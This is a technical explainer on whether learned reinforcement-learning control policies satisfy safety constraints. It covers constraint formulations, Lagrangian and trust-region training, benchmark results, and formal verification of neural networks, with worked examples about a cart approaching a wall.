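# Explaining and Verifying That Learned Control Policies Satisfy Their Constraints

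## What does it mean for a learned controller to satisfy a constraint?

A learned control policy is a rule, found by a computer through training, that turns what a machine observes into its next action. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the computer tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, data-centre cooling and healthcare among the uses of reinforcement learning.

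A constraint is a requirement that a controller must meet whatever the reward. For example, a drone must not hit the wall, however quickly it would otherwise reach its target. Engineers can seldom tell from a network's parameters whether it satisfies a constraint, and watching it run for an afternoon may not be enough to tell either.

### The cart and its loop

A very small control problem shows most of the difficulties. A cart is d cells from a wall and has a speed v of 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the controller accelerates, holds or brakes, which changes v by +1, 0 or −1 (v always stays between 0 and 3), and the cart then moves v cells towards the wall. The constraint is that d must never fall below 1. This problem resembles a one-dimensional version of Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues,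 2020) uses Racetrack to compare ways of training a simulated driver.

Researchers describe problems like this as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states (here the pairs of d and v), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

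Each action a running policy takes changes the state, and the new state determines its next action. This circuit is the closed loop, and a constraint like the cart's is a property of the whole loop. Suppose the cart is at d = 3 with v = 3, which the constraint allows. If it brakes, it moves two cells to d = 1, which is also allowed, but if it brakes again, it moves one more cell to d = 0 and crashes. The other actions only make it crash sooner, so the mistake lies in some earlier step that looked harmless. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because the errors compound.

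### Why a high reward is not enough

Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected return, which is the total reward in a run, averaged over possible runs, with later rewards usually counting for less. Gros and colleagues gave their Racetrack driver 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise. We can compare two cart policies under the same rewards, starting each from many different positions and taking 5% off a reward's value for each step of delay. The quick policy takes six steps, parking beside the wall in 90% of runs and hitting it in the other 10%. The slow policy takes twelve steps and never crashes. The quick policy's expected return is 0.735 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50), or about 62.5, and the slow policy's is 0.540 × 100, or 54. Training on reward alone would therefore favour the quick policy, even though it crashes in 10% of runs.

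A larger penalty can reverse the ranking. At −500 per crash, the quick policy's score drops to about 29. But someone has to guess the right penalty, and a policy that crashes will still win wherever speed is worth enough. With a constraint, extra speed can't make up for a violation.

The pull towards danger also appears beyond this numerical example. Gros and colleagues found that drivers trained to imitate time-optimal moves took riskier paths than drivers trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the quickest path running very close to dangerous states. A driver that makes the best move every time can follow that path safely, but a learned driver can't because it is always slightly off.

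Averages also hide rare events. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid rewarded for staying upright. After 300,000 training episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of a few thousand would very probably have found no falls. Whether such rare failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. They imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For this company, a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles is worse than no car, and showing by ordinary test drives that it crashes less often would take at least 100 million miles.

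For these reasons, researchers often write the constraint separately from the reward. In *ROVER* (2025), a method for checking robot policies from outside, the driver in a Mario Kart simulation earned reward for passing checkpoints, keeping moving, staying on the road and finishing the lap quickly. The safety rules were separate formulas, and the researchers recorded 100 runs of the trained driver for evaluation. The reward already included staying on the road, but the other terms in the sum could outweigh it.

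### Four kinds of constraint

Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways to write a safety constraint in reinforcement learning. They differ largely in whether the limit applies to every run, to an average, or to a probability. Requirements about the order of events need a different notation.

The cart's own rule is a limit in every state. It requires d ≥ 1 at each step of each run, so a single violation in a billion runs breaks it.

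A limit on expected total cost is looser. The designer assigns a cost to each step, adds up the costs over a run, and requires the average over runs to stay within a budget:

E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ budget

A limit on the average suits quantities such as brake wear, where an occasional excess does little harm. Suppose the limit is an average of four brakings per run. A policy that never brakes in half its runs and brakes eight times in the other half meets this limit exactly, although half its runs go over it by four. Anyone who wants no run to exceed four brakings needs a stricter constraint, one that holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

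The third kind limits the probability that a run contains any violation:

P(d < 1 at some step of the run) ≤ δ

The requirement should specify the length of the run, because risk accumulates over steps. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of violating the constraint, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps is about 63%.

We can make the cart's floor slippery, like the wet road in Racetrack, so that with probability 0.1 the chosen change of speed fails and v stays as it was. From d = 7 and v = 3, one policy brakes at once and another holds its speed for one step before braking. On a dry floor the early braker stops at d = 4 and the late braker at d = 1, so both satisfy the every-state limit. On the slippery floor, each failed attempt to brake carries the cart v cells further. The early braker has three cells to spare and crashes in 3.7% of runs. The late braker has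 none, so it must brake successfully three times in a row, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and it crashes in 27.1% of runs. Only the early braker satisfies a 5% limit on the crash probability, and both policies break the every-state limit because some of their runs crash.

A policy can also meet a limit on the probability of a violation while breaking a limit on expected cost, or the reverse. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, a cart that reaches the wall stays there, and each step with d < 1 adds 1 to the cost. The limits are 0.25 on expected cost and 5% on the probability of a violation. A fast policy hits the wall in 2% of runs, always at the sixth step, so each of those runs has 15 steps in violation. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, which breaks the cost limit, although the policy meets the probability limit. A slow policy reaches the wall in 20% of runs, but only at the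 last step. Its expected cost is 0.20, so it meets the cost limit, but its probability of a violation is four times the limit.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress this mismatch in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* because much of safe reinforcement learning works with expected cost, while many robot requirements are about probability, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle during a run. A limit on expected cost can still guarantee a limit on probability. A run with a violation contains at least one violating step, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps. Keeping that number below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability below 5%, but it also rules out the fast policy above, whose 2% chance of a violation was acceptable.

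None of these formulas can say that one thing must happen before another. For that, engineers use temporal logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain its most common form, linear temporal logic. It starts from statements that are true or false in a state, such as "v = 0", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not" and with four words about time:

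- "next": true at the following step;
- "eventually": true now or at some later step;
- "always": true now and at every later step;
- "until": one statement stays true up to the moment when another becomes true, and that moment must come.

The cart's basic rule is "always d ≥ 1". A rule about order might be "d > 2 until v = 0", which requires the cart to stop at least once before it enters the last two cells. From d = 7 and v = 3, the early braker stops at d = 4 on the dry floor and complies. A cart that brakes twice, holds its speed for three steps and then brakes again passes through d = 5, 4, 3 and 2 and stops at d = 1. It satisfies the basic rule but breaks the rule about order, because it reaches d = 2 before it has stopped. Manganaris and colleagues give a more complex example, an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is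 busy, and must visit the break room at some point.

Signal temporal logic extends the language to measured quantities and time windows, and it gives a margin as well as a yes-or-no result. For "always d ≥ 1", the margin is the smallest value of d − 1 during the run, which is 3 for the cart that brakes early and 0 for the cart that stops at d = 1. A constraint precise enough for a computer to check in this way is called a specification.

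### Trained, proved, forced, understood

"The controller satisfies its constraints" can mean four things, and it is worth asking which one the speaker has in mind.

To say that a learned controller satisfies a constraint may be a claim about its history, that its developers trained the policy under the constraint with a penalty or a cost limit. Mestres and colleagues note that established methods of this type generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

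It may mean that someone has proved that, under the finished policy, no run of this model from these starting states reaches d < 1.

Alternatively, the system may force compliance, for example with a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. Even if the policy always accelerates, the shield can keep it from hitting the wall. The policy and shield together then satisfy the constraint, though the policy alone would crash within a few steps.

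The fourth meaning is that a person can understand why the controller acts as it does. For example, an operator may see that the cart brakes where it does because, at speed 3, it travels three more cells before it can stop. Such understanding is valuable, but a proof does not necessarily provide it, since a computer can check every case without showing anyone why the constraint holds. Nor does understanding replace a proof, because a policy with a convincing explanation can still crash.

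Methods for checking a controller against its specification differ in what they can prove. The cart has 40 states, from ten distances and four speeds, so a program can follow every possible run. This technique, called model checking, either confirms the specification or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. Falsification only searches for counterexamples, so failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

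Realistic controllers have far too many states to list, so their verifiers often compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything that can happen and perhaps more. For example, a crude checker might assume that the cart always moves three cells per step. For a cart at d = 4 with v = 1 that brakes at once, it predicts d = 1 and then d = −2 and raises an alarm, although the real cart stops at d = 4. This checker is sound, meaning it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its assumptions hold. It is not complete, because a complete method always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false all-clear can lead to a crash. Marzari and colleagues compare tools that are sound and complete, tools that are only sound, and tools that offer a probabilistic guarantee.

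### Verification, validation and what a guarantee rests on

All of this concerns verification, which shows that a system meets its specification. Validation is a separate matter and asks whether the specification expresses what people want. In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification checks a product against each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended purpose in the intended environment.

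A 1993 accident that involved no learned component shows how much the answers can differ. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the accident. The aircraft's logic released the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that help it slow down, only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required compression on both sides. These conditions are sensible for equipment that must not deploy in the air.

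In Warsaw, the right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Neither condition could hold until then, because one set of wheels was still in the air. The spoilers and reversers came on too late to stop the aircraft on the remaining runway, and two people died. Extra approach speed, a strong tailwind and heavy rain also contributed. The logic worked as specified, and a proof of that would have been correct, but the specified conditions did not cover every real landing.

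A guarantee therefore depends on the specification and also on the world model, which describes how the environment behaves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its definition, which requires a verifier to show that a system satisfies a safety specification with respect to a world model. The late-braking cart is provably safe on a dry floor. On the slippery floor, it crashes in more than a quarter of its runs, but the proof is still valid because it only covers the dry floor.

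Statistical evidence also depends on assumptions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method that checks a Racetrack driver by simulating many runs. The method treats the neural network as a black box, but it needs a formal, executable model of the track. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe test miles are weak evidence of future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that a model's overall predictive accuracy does not by itself establish safety, since errors in observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

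Whether a controller satisfies its constraint also depends on its sensors. The aircraft in Warsaw had no direct measurement of whether it had landed, only of strut compression and wheel speed. Suppose the cart's policy, at speed 3, holds when the measured distance is 7 or more and brakes when it is 6 or less. With exact measurements and a dry floor, the cart never hits the wall, provided it starts with room to stop. But if the sensor reads one cell too high, the policy receives a 7 at a true distance of 6 and holds. The cart then reaches d = 3 with v = 3, where no action can prevent a collision.

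## Does training under a constraint make a policy obey it?

Developers can train a policy to keep its expected cost within a limit, but training may fail to achieve this. Even a policy that meets the limit may break the rule its designer had in mind. The cart, for example, braked four times per run on average but more than four times in half its runs.

### The constrained problem

Researchers write this task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a cost c for each step and a limit b on the expected total cost. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

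maximise J(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ b

Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. For a small problem with a known model, such as the cart, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Policies with thousands of parameters need other methods.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but crosses a forbidden zone, which counts as one violation. The slow route earns 6 with no violations. The limit is 0.1 expected violations per run. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected number of violations is p. The return grows with p, so the best policy takes the fast route as often as the limit allows, which is one run in ten,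 for an expected return of 6.4.

This policy satisfies the constraint even though one run in ten contains a violation. Better training would not remove those violations, because the optimal solution includes them.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty and lets training set its size. The penalty per unit of cost is the multiplier, λ. For the two routes, the combined score is

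L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1)

With the penalty included, the fast route is worth 10 − λ and the slow route is worth 6. The fast route is better if λ is below 4, the slow route is better if λ is above 4, and they tie at 4.

Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The computer runs the present policy and records rewards and costs.
2. It updates two further networks, called critics in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which estimate the reward and the cost still to come from each state.
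3. It adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. It adjusts the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)), where η is a step size. The penalty therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

We can follow this cycle on the two routes with η = 1, assuming that step 3 always finds the best policy. λ starts at 0, and the robot always takes the fast route. This exceeds the limit by 0.9, so λ rises by 0.9 per cycle until it reaches 4.5, where the slow route is better. The cost then drops to zero, and λ falls by 0.1 per cycle until it is below 4 and the robot switches back. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route in one cycle out of ten, so the average cost over all cycles meets the limit. But the final policy takes the fast route either always or never. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still switches between the two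 routes.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, describe this as a general weakness of the method. Its usual guarantees hold for a random mixture of all the policies produced during training. To use the mixture, a developer would have to store every policy and draw one at random, and that policy could still violate the constraint badly. In practice, developers deploy the last policy, which Lu and colleagues show oscillating on a problem with only two actions. They prove that a modified algorithm converges to a single policy. Their changes include a bonus for randomness, which makes the policy shift gradually as λ changes. The proof covers policies stored as tables or built from fixed features, but not deep neural networks.

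The method also needs tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting multiplier or step size can reduce reward, while small ones risk violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) addresses this by setting the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that responds to the present excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the PID version violated the limit less during training than the plain one on every easiest-level task where either version violated it.

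### Limiting the size of each change

In the plain Lagrangian method, policies may break the constraint during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that tries to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the constraint. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at each update.

CPO uses runs of the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of a slightly different one. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, these estimates match the true values and slopes at the current policy but become less reliable further away. CPO therefore searches only a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by an average divergence of at most δ. Among the policies in this region whose estimated cost meets the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated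 reward. If no policy qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It then shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the constraint.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the idealised update satisfies

J_C(new policy) ≤ b + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy. The guarantee is therefore of a limited excess, and the excess can be large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. To bring the excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, and training would crawl.

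The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than the permitted area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near the limit in every environment. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. A four-legged robot, for example, complied until it learned to run at around iteration 350, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Fixed penalties did worse on the same robot. A penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 kept the robot from learning to earn any reward.

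### What a multiplier explains

Training under constraints produces one multiplier per constraint, which an operator can read as the rate at which reward increases as that constraint is relaxed. In the two-route problem, λ = 4 means that the limit is binding and that relaxing it slightly would add 4 units of reward per extra expected violation. For example, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the best return from 6.4 to 6.8. If the robot also had a limit on battery use with a multiplier of 0, relaxing that limit would add no reward.

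The rate at which reward changes with the limit applies only near the current limit. Once the limit reaches 1, the robot can take the fast route every time, and loosening the limit further gains nothing. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the reward gained from each further unit of loosening can only shrink. Tomilin and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. The team trained policies with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and tightening from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening from 25 to 35 gained. An operator who used the rate at 25 to judge a stricter limit would underestimate the loss.

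A multiplier doesn't show whether the policy complies. At λ = 4, both routes score 6 after the penalty, so the same multiplier is consistent with a robot that takes the fast route always, never or one time in ten. It also doesn't show which runs will contain violations or how much harm each violation does. Its size depends on the units of reward. If every reward doubles, the multiplier rises to 8, even though the robot is no more dangerous.

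The final value of λ may not be the right penalty weight either. In the cycle above, it could be anything from 3.9 to 4.5 or more, depending on when training stopped. But a multiplier that is still rising at the end of training suggests that the policy has not met the constraint, because the update raises it only while the measured cost exceeds the limit. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the multipliers for the temperature constraints grew during training. Early policies followed power demand closely and broke the constraints, while later policies followed demand only where the constraints allowed it.

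### From the theorem to a neural network

Paternain and colleagues also give the main theoretical reason to expect the Lagrangian method to work. For any λ, the best achievable combined score is at least as high as the best return under the constraint. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this score, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best constrained return. For the two routes, the best score is 10 − 0.9λ when λ is below 4 and 6 + 0.1λ when it is above. The minimum, at λ = 4, is 6.4. The best constrained return is also 6.4, so the gap is zero.

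Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets the constraints with some margin. The key step is showing that, for any two policies and any weighting, some policy achieves the weighted average of their expected rewards and costs, just as the robot can mix its routes in any proportion.

The proof lets a policy assign any probabilities to its actions, which a neural network may not be able to do. Suppose the robot's network can only pick one route and always take it. It must pick the slow route, which earns 6, but the dual problem still gives 6.4, leaving a gap of 0.4. If a network can approximate every policy to within ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), which equals 100ε when γ = 0.99. They concede that most networks in use are not this flexible, since they output only the mean, and sometimes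 the variance, of a distribution. If the fast route passes an obstacle on the left and the slow route passes it on the right, a network that outputs one average steering angle cannot represent a 10–90 mixture of the two.

Paternain and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes that each policy update comes within a fixed distance of the best possible score, which a developer cannot practically check for a deep network. In their grid world with a short unsafe bridge and a long safe one, the gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly in each cycle, and closed more slowly when they took a single gradient step per cycle. The gap widened when they made the policy's table of states coarser, and with the coarsest tables the agent could not learn a successful policy.

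Estimating J_C from finite data adds further error. Suppose the robot really takes the fast route in 15% of runs and each batch contains 20 runs. About 40% of batches will show two violations or fewer, which looks compliant, so the multiplier will stay the same or fall when it should rise.

### What benchmarks have measured

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and ten training runs for each combination. They then averaged the cost of the final policies. PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the costs, met the limit in 12% of cases. Its constrained version, PPO-Lagrangian, met it in 96%, and its one miss had an average cost of 25.3.

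Policies that complied sometimes performed poorly at the task. On the hardest version of a task in which a robot pushes a block towards a moving goal, PPO-Lagrangian cut the average cost from PPO's 461.3 to 24.9, but the reward fell from 49.5 to 5.8. In another task, where a six-legged robot had to walk with four of its feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian kept the cost to 1.4 but got a reward of 0.0.

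Results from other benchmarks are less favourable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists PPO-Lagrangian's costs on HASARD, a benchmark in which the policy plays a first-person game from images. At the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in five of six tasks, by 4% to 12%.

These figures are all averages, which can hide many bad episodes. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of episodes that stayed within a limit of 25 during the last fifth of training. They compared CPO with EVO, which models the extreme end of the cost distribution, and with their own method, SteinGate. The table gives that share, followed by the average return of the compliant episodes.

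| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.21 | 98.8%, 3.68 | 98.7%, 9.77 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.16 | 99.0%, 44.27 | 99.2%, 46.15 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.86 | 99.7%, 3.23 | 99.8%, 12.65 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.24 | 99.5%, 15.64 | 99.7%, 16.77 |

In CarGoal1, CPO also violated the average-cost constraint it was training for. Its average cost was above the limit for long stretches, so averaging does not explain all of its violations.

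A policy can also finish training within its limit after violating it many times. With a limit of 25, Yu and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian finished at 22.46 on Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and at 13.49 on Walker2d, a two-legged one. However, 38.7% of the logged training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d were over the limit. On a similar task with a humanoid robot, Tomilin and colleagues found that three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the limit during training, although all four ended within it. P3O exceeded it by more than 25 on average over the whole of training. These violations harm nobody in simulation, but a robot that learns on a factory floor would commit them in the real world.

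More training can make a policy violate its constraint more often. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that learn how long to wait between actions, trained with a multiplier and a violation budget of 0.01. On a pendulum, the best saved version violated the constraint at a rate of 7.95% and the final version at 43.49%, with huge differences between training runs. On a quadrotor drone, the rate rose from 35.40% to 59.35%. A companion system that overrode the action whenever it predicted a violation had no violations, by construction.

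The number of violations does not measure their size. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network learns from recorded training histories and adapts to a new task without changing its parameters. On Ant, adding a multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%. But the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23, because the episodes over budget exceeded it by about 12 instead of 7.

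Yu and colleagues used five training runs and Chemingui and colleagues used six, which is enough to trust a gap like 26% against 99% but not to rank methods with similar results. On their easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for final scores extended 40% on either side of the mean with three runs and 22% with five.

### Stricter constraints

The simplest response is to train with a tighter limit than the real one. With a limit of 0.05, the robot takes the fast route one time in twenty and earns 6.2. Only a limit of zero rules out the fast route, and the zero-gap theorem does not cover that case because no policy can stay strictly below a zero limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) tightens the limit by a small margin to absorb learning errors. The "zero violation" in its title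 refers to the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues instead added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, which generally improved compliance.

A fixed margin may not be enough. Yu and colleagues compared variants of their method on Ant. When they designed the penalty around the full limit, 52.9% of updates violated that limit. Designing it around half the limit reduced this to 24.8%, and a penalty that adapted to the current average cost reduced it to 6.7%. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, the adaptive version still violated the limit in 27.1% of updates.

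Other methods constrain the worst runs instead of the average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. The policy that earns 6.4 has a CVaR of 1 at the 10% level, because every run in its worst tenth contains a violation. A CVaR limit of 0.1 lets the robot take the fast route only once in a hundred runs, which lowers its earnings to 6.04. *TRC* (2023) builds a CVaR limit into a trust-region update like CPO's.

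But the worst tenth of 20 runs is only two runs, and the policy changes while the computer collects them. Chemingui and colleagues argue that this makes direct estimates of rare events unstable. SteinGate avoids them by comparing the recorded costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. When the two differ too much, it stops optimizing reward and only reduces cost until they match again. The table shows the benefit, but also that SteinGate's compliant episodes on PointGoal1 earned about half as much reward as CPO's.

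Requirements like the cart's apply to every state, and some methods train for that directly. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a method in which a network learns a separate multiplier for each state. Suppose the cart is six cells from the wall at speed 3, where braking would still stop it in time, but the policy holds its speed. The multiplier for that state would grow, so an engineer could see where the policy goes wrong, which a single multiplier for all states cannot show. The convergence proof requires the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest, and it guarantees only a locally optimal policy. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a method designed to satisfy the constraint in every state with high probability. Like CPO, the method needs a recovery step and a line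 search, because approximation errors can produce updates that break the constraint.

Sauté (2022) is designed to satisfy the constraint in every run. It adds the remaining cost budget to the policy's observations, so that the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, it met the limit of 25 in only a quarter of cases, and its average cost on the easiest navigation task was 94.0. The results depended heavily on the discount applied to the budget. With a discount of 0.95, costs were between 84 and 102, far above the limit. With 0.999, the robots met the limit on all three tasks tested, but their reward was negative on two of them.

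## Can one decision of a neural network be proved safe?

Training under a constraint does not guarantee that a policy obeys it, so engineers also need to check the finished network. They can check as little as a single decision, by determining whether the controller could choose a forbidden action given what it observes now.

This is easy for the cart, because a program can run the network on all 40 states and check each output. But if the distance is a measurement such as 5.83, there are too many possible inputs to try one by one, so the check has to cover a whole region of them at once.

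A verifier for single decisions takes a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The property holds if f(x) is outside Y for every x in X. For the cart, X might contain every distance from 4 to 6 at speed 3. If the network scores each action and the cart takes the highest-scoring one, Y contains all outputs in which braking does not score highest. The survey by Marzari and colleagues gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains all the sensor readings that noise could produce, and Y contains the outputs that choose "forward".

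A very small network can illustrate the methods. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The network must keep y above −0.1. Over the first half of the region, y rises from 0 to 0.5, and then it stays at 0.5, so the network is safe. It is difficult to get a computer to prove this kind of property without a graph for networks with thousands of inputs.

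### Searching for a violating input

One approach is to search for an input that violates the property. If the search covers every case and finds none, the property holds. Each ReLU is either off (its output is 0) or on (its output equals its input), and once those states are fixed, the whole network is a linear formula. A linear programming solver can then look for a violation quickly.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking every combination of on and off. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a ReLU's input and output disagree for a while and repairs the disagreement later. In the small network, the solver might start with x = 0, a first ReLU output of 0 and a second of 0.1. This gives y = −0.1, a violation, but the second ReLU's output should be 0. Correcting it raises y to 0, which removes the violation. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits the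 problem into two cases. If the second ReLU is off, y = x, which is never negative. If it is on, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Neither case allows a violation, so the network is safe.

Mixed-integer solvers instead represent the same cases by giving each ReLU a variable that must be 0 for off or 1 for on, and write everything else as linear inequalities. The solver can then find the exact minimum of y, which here is 0. Marabou, a tool that extends Reluplex, belongs to this family, and the survey by Marzari and colleagues lists it as both sound and complete. When a property fails, these methods also produce a specific input that violates it, which helps engineers debug the policy.

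### Bounding every possible output

The other approach computes a range that must contain every output. Interval bound propagation does this one operation at a time. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. From these ranges, the difference y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least 0 − 0.5 and at most 1 − 0, so it lies in [−0.5, 1].

This range is an over-approximation because interval arithmetic treats the x in each term as independent. The value −0.5 requires x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, but both terms share the same x. If the range missed Y entirely, the network would be safe, and if it lay entirely inside Y, every input would violate the property. Here it lies only partly inside Y, so the result is inconclusive.

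Splitting the region removes much of the error:

- For x in [0, 0.5], the first term lies in [0, 0.5] and the second is 0, so y lies in [0, 0.5].
- For x in [0.5, 1], the first term lies in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0, 1].

Both ranges stay above −0.1, which proves the property.

Linear bound propagation can prove it without a split, because it writes its bounds as linear functions of x. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output then lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the second ReLU, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5x. Therefore y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative.

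The upper bound depends on α. Setting α = 0 gives y ≤ 1, while α = 1 gives y ≤ 0.5, the true maximum. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but not exact. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses the example of a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Interval bounds give an output range of −56 to 32, the linear method CROWN gives −42 to 24.3, and the true range is −33.0 to 18.9. If outputs below −45 were forbidden, CROWN would prove the network safe, but interval bounds would not. If outputs below −35 were forbidden, the network would still be safe, but neither method could prove it without splitting.

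### Why the problem is hard

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n on/off combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for solvers. The paper describes Reluplex's approach, splitting a ReLU only when necessary, as one way to reduce it.

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the obstacle entirely, because the problem is NP-hard. A general verifier could solve any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up such terms for all the clauses. A second total, of ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, rules out fractional inputs, because each term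 is 0 when its variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If Y is the set of outputs where both totals are 0, any input that reaches Y solves the 3-SAT problem. No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

Branch and bound doesn't change the worst case, but it often avoids most of the work. It repeats the following steps:

1. Compute bounds on the output for a region.
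2. If they miss Y, set the region aside as proved.
3. If some input in the region gives an output in Y, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, split the region and repeat the steps for each part.

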